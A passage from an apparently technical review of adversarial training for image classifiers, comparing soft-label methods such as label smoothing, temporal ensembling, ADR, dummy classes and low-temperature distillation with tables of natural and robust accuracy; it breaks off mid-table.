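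To make the examples, they searched the training set for the digit of another class that was most similar to a test digit after small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit's pixels to be closer to that digit's, within the limit. They also made some examples by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of a group of people agreed on a new label. Limits are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps.

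| Pictures | People gave a new label (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean digits | 0 |
| Limit 0.3, automatic | 21 |
| Limit 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| Limit 0.4, automatic | 37 |
| Limit 0.4, by hand | 88 |

One network in the study was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the examples made by hand at that limit, its answers agreed with people's only 12% of the time, because it kept the original label, as its designers had intended, on digits that had been changed into something else.

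These limits are roughly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist such large perturbations. They expected the conflict to appear on other datasets once networks became robust enough.

### Can people recognise attacked CIFAR-10 pictures?

Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the successful attacks on their CIFAR-10 network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy. The network misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4 assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

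On average, the people were right about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 was right about 44%. The human average was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which puts human accuracy on the clean versions between 85% and 89%. Some of the pictures were evidently hard to recognise even before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and these pictures often clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

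If people classified all the remaining 7,371 attacked test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that the team's scaling laws predict for unlimited perfect data, and the team concluded that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

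The invalid pictures make up 7.27% of the test set, so they can account for at most 7.27 of the 19.97 points in this network's natural-robust gap. People could still recognise nearly three quarters of the pictures that the network misclassified. Wrong inherited labels therefore explain some of the gap at 8/255, but less than half of it.

The size of that part is uncertain. The three raters were a small and unusual sample because they came from the team that built the network. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse against perturbations designed to fool people. The number of invalid pictures also depends on the network. The paper cites earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

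The team's preliminary results show that attacks can produce invalid pictures during training too. If perturbations look more like real objects as a network becomes more robust, wrong labels should become more common late in training, when robust overfitting sets in. Researchers could test this by asking people to label the attacked training pictures from successive epochs.

### Wrong labels between well-separated classes

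A ceiling near 90% seems to conflict with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Any two CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some pixel value, and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8. A perturbed cat is therefore still far from every dog in the dataset, which makes it hard to see how it could look like a dog.

MNIST shows that the two findings are compatible. The smallest distance between training digits of different classes is 0.737, more than twice the limit of 0.3, yet people gave new labels to 21% of the automatically perturbed digits at that limit. The 0.737 figure applies only to pictures in the dataset, which doesn't include the perturbed ones. People classify perturbed pictures by looking for shapes, and even a faint shape can determine the label they choose, regardless of which dataset picture has the smallest pixel difference.

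Separation guarantees that some classifier could give the original label to every perturbed copy of the pictures that Yang and colleagues measured. That classifier would score perfectly under AutoAttack, although its labels would differ from people's on the pictures that now show a different object. The human result is therefore an upper limit only for classifiers that label these pictures as people do.

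This limits how far better labels can raise measured robust accuracy. If an attack changed an image of a cat so that people saw a dog, a network that had perfectly learned the labels people would choose would answer "dog", and the benchmark would count that as an error. More truthful labels would therefore lower measured robust accuracy where the perturbation changes the class, though they are compatible with high robust accuracy where it shifts only the probabilities and the most probable class stays the same.

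## What happens when labels are softened without a teacher network?

Training labels can be softened without human votes or a separately trained network. The simplest method gives every wrong class the same small probability, and other methods use the network's own earlier predictions. Soft labels might help because they describe ambiguous pictures more accurately, or because they restrain the network's confidence. Comparing the methods helps to separate these two effects, because their labels contain different amounts of information about individual pictures.

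### Uniform label smoothing

With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\gamma$, label smoothing replaces the one-hot label $y$ with

$$\tilde y_i = (1-\gamma)\,y_i + \frac{\gamma}{K} .$$

A cat that looks like a dog and a cat that looks like no other animal get the same label. The cross-entropy with this label is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\tilde y, p) = (1-\gamma)\,H(y,p) \;+\; \gamma\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i\right).$$

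The label-smoothing loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary training loss on the one-hot label, and the second penalises very small probabilities for any class, whatever the image shows. With ten classes and a weight of $\gamma = 0.1$ on the second part, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.5. With a one-hot label alone, the loss keeps falling as that lead grows. Smoothing therefore limits confidence, and a gain from it is evidence of regularisation.

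In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues asked whether label smoothing could replace adversarial training. Networks trained on soft labels alone do not withstand strong attacks. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on human label distributions, which carry more information than smoothed labels, but without adversarial training. Those networks had 1% accuracy against PGD at half the usual perturbation limit. Wu and colleagues add that heavy smoothing can make a network prone to gradient masking. Researchers now mostly combine mild smoothing with adversarial training.

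Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, compared that combination with other remedies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives AutoAttack results for the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and for the last epoch. They chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which slightly inflates the best-checkpoint result in every row.

| Adversarial training with | Natural, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Natural, last epoch (%) | Robust, last epoch (%) |
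|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot labels | 83.75 | 47.74 | 84.82 | 41.84 |
| label smoothing | 82.68 | 49.02 | 85.16 | 44.39 |
| co-teaching | 81.94 | 49.60 | 82.22 | 48.49 |
| temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 50.59 | 82.79 | 49.62 |

At the best checkpoint, smoothing raised robust accuracy by 1.28 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.07, so the gap narrowed while the drop in natural accuracy grew. Without a full trade-off curve, it is unclear how much of this is an improvement and how much is one accuracy traded for the other. At the last epoch both accuracies were higher with smoothing, so it does slow robust overfitting. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, smoothing added only about half a point of robust accuracy. One would expect a regulariser to help less when there are more data, although those experiments used TRADES.

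Co-teaching keeps the labels one-hot and trains two networks together. Each network selects the training pictures for the other, leaving out those whose labels look unreliable. This raised robust accuracy by 1.86 points, more than smoothing did, but lowered natural accuracy by 1.81 points. Some training pictures evidently reduce robustness on balance, and leaving them out is an alternative to changing their labels.

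### Are the same pictures hard for every network?

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the network memorising one-hot labels. Like Dong, Liu and Shang, they accept that a label may be right for the clean image but object to requiring full confidence in it for every perturbed copy. They argue that late in training, the network starts to fit the images for which this requirement is unreasonable, which makes it less robust on new images.

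The first experiment tested whether adversarially trained networks can memorise arbitrary labels by giving every CIFAR-10 training picture a random class. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES matched the random labels on 99.80% of the clean training pictures and 99.55% under attack. Plain adversarial training learned the random labels only when the perturbation limit was 1/255 or less, and neither larger networks nor different optimisers helped.

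TRADES can learn random labels, unlike plain adversarial training, because its loss on clean images lets the network memorise those first and extend its answers to the perturbed copies later. In plain adversarial training, every change in the weights also changes the attack, and the gradients vary too much between steps for the network to make progress on random labels. When Dong, Xu and colleagues began with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on perturbed ones, plain adversarial training learned the random labels too.

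This experiment shows that TRADES does not protect against a bad label, even though it never applies the label to a perturbed copy of the image. Once the network has memorised the label for the clean image, the second term of the loss trains it to predict the same label throughout the surrounding box. This may explain some of the overfitting that remains with TRADES.

With the correct labels, robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation limit was small, as Dong, Liu and Shang also found. Dong, Xu and colleagues then ranked all the training pictures by their loss under attack in two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, so the two rankings put roughly 92% of all pairs of pictures in the same order. Between a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18, the coefficient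 was 0.78, which corresponds to about 89% of pairs. Many of the pictures with the highest loss were difficult to recognise, and some seemed to have the wrong label.

The high correlations show that difficulty depends mostly on the picture and very little on chance in training, but they don't show that the label causes the difficulty. A mislabelled picture, an ambiguous one and a correctly labelled but unusual one would all be hard for every network, and Sanyal and colleagues traced much of the lost clean accuracy to the unusual ones. Comparing the difficulty ranking with human votes would help distinguish these cases.

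A similar experiment on test pictures suggests that only some of the pictures on which networks consistently fail are ambiguous. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different method of adversarial training. On more than 80% of the test pictures, either all four networks withstood a ten-step PGD attack or all four failed. They report that all four failed on up to 40% of the pictures. But fewer than 20% of the test pictures have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more in CIFAR-10H. If the networks all fail on close to 40% of the pictures, people largely agree on the labels of at least half of those.

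### Targets from the network's own predictions

Temporal ensembling, the remedy that Dong, Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training picture. After every epoch, the average $\mathbf{p}_i$ for picture $x_i$ moves a tenth of the way towards the latest prediction:

$$\mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\mathbf{p}_i + 0.1\,f(x_i) .$$

The training loss keeps the one-hot label and adds a penalty for departing from this average, which the method first rescales to sum to one ($\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$):

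$$\max_{x_i'}\; \left\{ L(f(x_i'), y_i) + w\,\|f(x_i') - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i\|_2^2 \right\} .$$

The weight $w$ grows to 30 during training. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives the labelled class a probability of 0.80. With $w = 30$, and ignoring the attack, the loss is lowest when the network's output is about 0.81, so the one-hot label raises the network's confidence only slightly above the average. Pictures that the network learned easily have an average close to one-hot and are almost unaffected. Unlike label smoothing, this method therefore softens labels mainly for hard pictures.

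The next table shows AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Method | Natural, without ensembling (%) | Natural, with ensembling (%) | Robust, without ensembling (%) | Robust, with ensembling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 83.76 | 82.36 | 47.85 | 50.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.34 | 83.66 | 48.86 | 49.40 |
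| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.98 | 59.35 | 24.61 | 25.27 |
| SVHN | adversarial training | 89.00 | 90.09 | 46.61 | 51.44 |

In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, softening the labels without a teacher raised robust accuracy by 2.52 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.40, which narrowed the gap between them. With TRADES, most of the gain was in natural accuracy, so the gap widened from 32.48 to 34.26 points.

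The largest reported gain, 11 points of robust accuracy for TRADES on SVHN, is not a reliable measure of temporal ensembling. The baseline network had 59.50% accuracy against ten-step PGD but only 40.36% against AutoAttack, a much larger difference than in the other experiments. Temporal ensembling raised accuracy against ten-step PGD by only 0.31 points.

Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), the method of Wu and colleagues, averages the network's weights instead of its predictions. The averaged weights form a second network, which changes slowly and needs no training of its own. ADR builds the target for each picture in three steps:

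1. It computes the averaged network's output for the clean picture at temperature $\tau$, which gives the probabilities $P_t$.
2. It sets a mixing weight $\lambda_i = \lambda - (P_t^{\text{top}} - P_t^{y})$, limited to values between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the averaged network's most probable class and the labelled class, and it is zero when the two are the same.
3. It mixes the output with the one-hot label, so that the target is $\lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,y$.

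Suppose the averaged network gives a picture labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for the other classes combined, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Then $\lambda_i$ is 0.6, and the target is 0.58 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.12 for the others. Under this rule, the labelled class always keeps the highest probability. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the targets depend more on the averaged network as it improves.

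Wu and colleagues chose checkpoints on a validation set and tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Method | Natural, one-hot (%) | Natural, ADR (%) | Robust, one-hot (%) | Robust, ADR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 82.52 | 82.41 | 48.81 | 50.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.95 | 83.40 | 50.10 | 51.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 55.81 | 56.10 | 24.95 | 26.87 |
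| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.37 | 56.54 | 24.71 | 26.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | adversarial training | 45.87 | 48.19 | 18.06 | 19.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 48.49 | 51.82 | 17.35 | 19.17 |

Robust accuracy rose by between one and two points in every row, and natural accuracy rose in all but one. The natural-robust gap narrowed by up to 1.7 points on the CIFAR datasets and widened by up to 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gain is larger than chance variation, since robust accuracy against 100-step PGD had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points over five runs. The average gain was 2.31 points against that attack but 1.57 against AutoAttack, so about a third of the improvement disappears under the stronger test. Two standard checks found no sign of gradient masking. PGD reduced accuracy to zero when the perturbation limit was large enough, and using more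 than 16 steps made almost no difference.

ADR gives the clean picture and all its perturbed copies the same soft target. In plain adversarial training, it improves robustness by 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.92 on CIFAR-100. Dong, Liu and Shang, who computed a new label for each perturbed copy, reported similar gains of 1.70 and 1.57. The baselines differ slightly, but a gain of this size evidently doesn't require a separate label for each perturbed copy. This weakens the case that new labels help mainly by correcting the label a perturbed copy inherits from the clean picture.

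### Better labels or ordinary regularisation?

Label smoothing raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.28 points in one set of experiments, and ADR raised it by 1.57 points in another. Most of the robustness gain on that dataset may therefore not require information about individual images. Natural accuracy fell less with ADR, whose targets use that information, than with label smoothing (0.11 points versus 1.07).

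ADR becomes label smoothing as its temperature goes to infinity, because the averaged network's output becomes uniform, so Wu and colleagues could compare the two within one grid of settings. Natural accuracy was highest at a temperature of 3, and robust accuracy also depended on a suitable finite temperature. They also varied the weight $\beta$ in TRADES and found a better trade-off curve with ADR than with one-hot labels. Claims about the effect of labels should be tested with this kind of comparison. A third curve for smoothed labels would show how much of the improvement comes from the image-specific information in ADR's labels.

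Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, two regularisers that leave the labels unchanged, can replace much of ADR's gain. Weight averaging tests the averaged network that ADR already maintains. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights are changed slightly in ways chosen to raise that loss. The table shows how many points of accuracy ADR adds to plain adversarial training and to adversarial training that already uses both regularisers.

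| Dataset | Network | ADR alone, natural | ADR alone, robust | ADR added to both, natural | ADR added to both, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | −0.11 | +1.57 | +0.35 | +0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | −0.48 | +1.13 | −1.31 | +0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | +0.29 | +1.92 | −1.70 | +1.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | −1.36 | +0.90 | −0.90 | +0.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | +2.32 | +1.40 | −0.34 | +0.54 |
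| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | +2.41 | +1.09 | −1.91 | +0.11 |

The average gain in robust accuracy fell from 1.34 points to 0.56, and natural accuracy was lower in five of the six cases. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, adding ADR to both regularisers lowered natural and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that further softening can improve little because TRADES already uses soft targets when it compares perturbed copies with the network's own predictions. The most benefit remained on CIFAR-100, where many classes resemble each other and information about similar classes should be most useful.

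These results are compatible with bad labels causing some of the overfitting, since a regulariser also makes those labels harder to memorise. But if a method that leaves every label one-hot removes most of the harm from overfitting, better labels are only one of several remedies.

The gains from extra data also seem to overlap with the gains from these remedies. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with ADR and both regularisers had 57.36% natural and 28.50% robust accuracy without any extra images. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier recipe with a million generated images reached 56.87% and 28.50% on a similar network. Adding generated images to their own recipe raised the accuracies to 57.88% and 29.59%.

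### Softening the label as the perturbation grows

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, makes the target depend on the size of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho} .$$

The clean image keeps its one-hot label, and an image perturbed by the full permitted amount gets a label with equal probability for every class. The exponent $\rho$ sets how quickly the label softens in between. At the maximum perturbation, the network is trained to give low confidence rather than the correct class, so a system that uses it has to reject low-confidence inputs. Robust accuracy in the usual sense counts only whether the most probable class is correct, so it doesn't measure whether the network's confidence is low enough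 for these images to be rejected.

Adversarial vertex mixup also softens the label with distance from the clean image. It extends the perturbation beyond the attacked copy and trains on random points between the clean image and the extended endpoint. Both methods give a sharp photograph of a truck and a blurred one the same target after equally large perturbations, so neither represents how ambiguous a particular image is.

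Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the label as well as the image. Moving a little probability away from the labelled class raises the cross-entropy most if it goes to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. For a cat that resembles a dog, the attack therefore favours classes like "truck" over "dog", although an accurate soft label would favour "dog". If such labels improve robustness, the reason is more likely to be regularisation than more accurate labels.

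### Extra classes for attacked pictures

Wang, Liu and colleagues concluded from the consistent failures that a network should not have to put a picture and its perturbed copy in the same class. They double the number of classes from $C$ to $2C$, so that each original class has a dummy class as its partner. If the network chooses the dummy class for "cat", the system simply reports "cat". The training labels are "two-hot", which means that they can divide their probability between an original class and its dummy:

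$$\text{clean picture: } (\beta_1\,y,\;(1-\beta_1)\,y), \qquad \text{perturbed copy: } ((1-\beta_2)\,y,\;\beta_2\,y) .$$

The first half of each label covers the original classes and the second half covers the dummy classes. With the published settings, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, a clean cat image gets 0.75 "cat" and 0.25 "dummy cat", while its perturbed copy gets a one-hot label for "dummy cat". Neither label assigns any probability to "dog", so these soft labels do not represent ambiguity between real classes.

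The results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, look remarkable for plain adversarial training:

| Dataset | Method | Natural, usual classes (%) | Natural, dummy classes (%) | Robust, usual classes (%) | Robust, dummy classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 82.92 | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.67 | 77.74 | 47.62 | 48.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 56.56 | 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 |
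| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.39 | 55.41 | 24.51 | 25.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | adversarial training | 46.32 | 56.18 | 17.07 | 18.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 46.75 | 46.90 | 16.60 | 17.27 |

The gain of nearly 12 points in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously large for a change to the last layer and the labels. Gowal and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with a similar small network and 100 million generated images. Another reason for doubt is that an early version of the method, which assigned clean images entirely to the original classes and perturbed copies entirely to the dummy classes, had surprisingly high accuracy against ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but collapsed under AutoAttack. Wang, Liu and colleagues took this as a reason to use two-hot labels.

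AutoAttack itself can fail against this design. An ordinary attack tries to make the network abandon the correct class, and the easiest way to do that is to push the picture into the correct class's own dummy. The system then turns the answer back into the correct one. An attacker who knows about the pairing would give each real class $k$ the score

$$s_k = \max\left(z_k,\; z_{k+C}\right)$$

and look for a perturbation that raises another class's score above $s_y$. Wang, Liu and colleagues keep the conversion from dummy to original classes outside the network and regard this as a further obstacle to attackers. But robust accuracy is supposed to hold against someone who knows the defence, and a rule that subtracts $C$ from the class number is easy to take into account.

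*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) tested an attack aimed directly at the dummy-class mechanism, including when dummy classes are combined with plain adversarial training. It concludes that the high robustness reported for these defences is misleading, because conventional attacks inadvertently steer images into the dummy classes. The AutoAttack figures in the table are therefore not evidence that dummy classes narrow the gap. The gain in natural accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, but it may only reflect lower robustness, since normally trained networks are less robust and even more accurate.

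Class splitting, which Levi and Kontorovich proposed in 2024, also puts clean and perturbed images of the same class into separate classes. For the same reason, evaluating it requires an attack that treats the two halves of a class as one.

### Sharper labels for the hardest classes

Robust accuracy differs greatly between classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.44% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 overall but only 16.80% on its worst class. They investigated whether label softness affects these differences.

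A pilot experiment without a teacher compared two ways of smoothing labels when training a ResNet-18. The first gave the correct class 0.80 for every class and divided the other 0.20 among the nine wrong ones. The second gave the correct class 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Switching to the second raised accuracy against PGD on the two hardest classes from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average robust accuracy barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. Results were similar with MobileNet-v2.

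Sharper labels made the classes that networks find hardest more robust, which seems to contradict the ambiguity argument. Those classes, such as cats and dogs, are probably also among the ones people confuse most, so truthful labels for them would be softer than labels for trucks.

The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because the experiment didn't test soft labels that matched human votes in the hard classes. The starting label of 0.80 was already too soft. In CIFAR-10H, an average of about two out of 51 votes per image dissent, which corresponds to a label of roughly 0.96. For many pictures in the hard classes, 0.95 is therefore closer to the human votes than 0.80. The smoothed labels also spread the remaining probability evenly over all wrong classes, while people who mislabel a picture of a cat tend to choose "dog".

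The results for the easy classes are harder to reconcile with the argument. A label of 0.65 for a clear photograph of a truck is badly wrong, but making the easy classes' labels this much less accurate did not lower average robust accuracy. How soft one class's labels are relative to another's seems to matter more here than whether they are correct.

The cross-entropy gradient suggests why. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70. For a hard class, with a target of 0.95, the derivative with respect to the correct logit is $0.70 - 0.95 = -0.25$, so training still pushes the logit up. For an easy class, with a target of 0.65, it is $0.70 - 0.65 = +0.05$, so training pushes the logit slightly down. The boundary between the two therefore moves away from the hard class and towards the easy one, and would do so even if every picture were perfectly clear.

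Zhao and colleagues also prove, for two classes, that sharper labels for the hard class and softer labels for the easy class reduce the difference in error risk between the classes. However, they define error risk as the cross-entropy with the correct class, which depends on the model's confidence. Softer labels for the easy class can raise its cross-entropy without changing any predictions, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply that accuracy becomes more equal.

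Their full method does use a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. It gives each class its own temperature $\tau_k$ and adjusts it after every epoch according to the student's error risk $R_k$ on that class:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|} ,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over the classes and $\eta$ starts at 0.1. A class with above-average risk gets a lower temperature and therefore sharper labels. The natural comparison is RSLAD, the distillation method that it extends. Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 is the average over the worst tenth of the classes, and both robust columns use AutoAttack.

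| Dataset and student | Method | Natural accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 82.94 | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | class temperatures | 83.04 | 50.25 | 31.00 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | RSLAD | 82.96 | 50.67 | 23.90 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | class temperatures | 82.54 | 48.71 | 30.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 57.88 | 26.46 | 3.70 |
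| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | class temperatures | 56.76 | 25.39 | 5.60 |

Robust accuracy rose by two to six points on the worst classes but fell by one or two points on average. Adjusting the labels in this way redistributes robustness between classes, which may be worthwhile where an attacker can choose the weakest class.

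## Does distillation from a normally trained teacher narrow the gap?

Most of the soft labels discussed so far came from a fixed rule or from the network's own predictions. They can also come from a separate, normally trained teacher. Such a teacher classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so training a student on its outputs might recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses. The student could gain because the teacher's labels are soft, or because they carry information about the images that the dataset's labels lack. Few experiments separate these two effects.

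### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues made the first attempt in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, using distillation as a complete defence, without adversarial training. They argued, as Chen and Lee later did, that a one-hot label forces an overconfident prediction even when a picture has features of two classes, such as an 8 that contains the shape of a 3. Their method follows the distillation procedure of Hinton and colleagues, including resetting the student's temperature to 1 after training, but the teacher also trains at the high temperature and the student has the same architecture as the teacher.

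The team tested the method with an attack that can change only a limited number of pixels, but each by any amount. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also made the gradients that the attack uses up to $10^{30}$ times smaller. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

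According to the original paper, ideal training would make the student's outputs equal to the teacher's. Such a student would be exactly as easy to fool as the teacher, so there is reason to doubt the claimed benefit, which depends on training being imperfect.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attributed the apparent robustness of distilled networks to oversized logits, which masked the gradient. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. Dividing the logits by 100 restored the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the attack on the distilled network succeeded on 96.4% of pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on an ordinary network succeeded on 86% and needed 45 pixels, but Carlini and Wagner had adapted it to distilled networks.

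Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), extended the result to CIFAR-10. Its new attacks succeeded on every image tested, under three measures of perturbation size. Measured by the largest change to any pixel value, the average perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 was about 3 steps out of 255 without distillation and about 6 with it. Distillation may have made these attacks slightly harder, but the average was still below the customary limit of 8.

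The same paper varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the new attack found did not change (its correlation with temperature was −0.05). Adversarial examples made for an undistilled network also fooled the distilled one if the first network misclassified them with high enough confidence. Dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and this result remained unexplained.

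### What LTD changes

Low Temperature Distillation (LTD) keeps the softened labels but never changes the student's temperature. Chen and Lee first train a teacher normally on one-hot labels, then adversarially train a student of the same architecture with the loss

$$L_{\text{LTD}} = L\big(f(x),\, p^{\text{teacher}}_{\tau}(x)\big) + \lambda\, \Delta L\big(f(x'), f(x)\big).$$

The label $p^{\text{teacher}}_{\tau}(x)$ is the teacher's output for the clean image at temperature $\tau$. The student uses temperature 1 in both training and inference, which avoids the division by temperature that inflated the logits in defensive distillation.

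This is the TRADES loss with the teacher's output in place of the one-hot label, and $\lambda$ corresponds to TRADES's $\beta$. The teacher labels only clean images, so LTD addresses only the ambiguity of the clean image and doesn't correct a label that the attack has made wrong.

LTD also changes the training attack. TRADES uses the perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, while LTD uses the one that most increases the cross-entropy with the original one-hot label. Chen and Lee cite earlier work in which this substitution improved robust accuracy. Comparing LTD with the published TRADES network therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

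Chen and Lee propose a two-step search for the teacher's temperature. They first train substitute networks on soft labels without any attack, and set the upper limit at the temperature where natural accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10 this excluded a temperature of 50. They then search below that limit for the temperature that minimises the LTD loss.

The second step is flawed because changing the temperature also changes the lowest loss a student could reach. If $L$ is the cross-entropy, even a perfect student has a loss of 0.056 on the label (0.99, 0.01) and 0.500 on the label (0.80, 0.20). The search would therefore favour sharper labels whether or not they made the network more robust. For CIFAR-10, Chen and Lee support their choice of temperature 5 with AutoAttack results instead.

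They also tried an adversarially trained teacher, but the student's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%.

### Accuracy with and without LTD

The table compares LTD with the baselines that Chen and Lee took from RobustBench. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation. The gaps are subtractions.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Natural, baseline (%) | Natural, LTD (%) | Robust, baseline (%) | Robust, LTD (%) | Gap, baseline (points) | Gap, LTD (points) |
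|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92 | 85.63 | 53.08 | 55.09 | 31.84 | 30.54 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 85.36 | 85.21 | 56.17 | 56.90 | 29.19 | 28.31 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 60.38 | 64.32 | 28.86 | 31.13 | 31.52 | 33.19 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | another paper's network | 68.46 | 68.10 | 38.14 | 42.08 | 30.32 | 26.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | another paper's network | 64.02 | 62.40 | 34.96 | 36.82 | 29.06 | 25.58 |

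Robust accuracy is higher with LTD in every row of the table. The gap between natural and robust accuracy narrows on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but widens by 1.67 points on CIFAR-100, where natural accuracy rises more than robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 result is still the best in the table, since both accuracies improve by more than two points.

The teachers have the same architecture as the students, so comparing the two also shows how much adversarial training lowered natural accuracy. The teachers' natural accuracy was at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. Relative to those minimums, LTD reduces the drop from 9.58 to 8.87 points on CIFAR-10, with TRADES as the baseline, and from 16.62 to 12.68 points on CIFAR-100.

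The ImageNet improvement of nearly four points may come from the training recipe rather than the labels, because the baselines came from a different paper with a different recipe. Three earlier ResNet-50 networks in Chen and Lee's own list, all trained without LTD, have robust accuracies of 34.96%, 29.22% and 26.24%. These differ by more than eight points, so a difference of two to four points could easily come from the recipe. Chen and Lee attribute the improvement to ImageNet's many ambiguous pictures, which would support the label explanation.

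The CIFAR-10 comparison has a similar problem, because the published TRADES network dates from 2019 and later work improved its training settings. Chen and Lee's list includes a WRN-34-10, also trained with one-hot labels, from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021). It reached 85.49% natural and 53.94% robust accuracy. LTD gains 0.14 points of natural accuracy and 1.15 points of robust accuracy over that network.

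### Most of the CIFAR-10 gain appears at temperature 1

Chen and Lee varied the teacher's temperature on CIFAR-10 with everything else in LTD unchanged.

| Teacher's temperature | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
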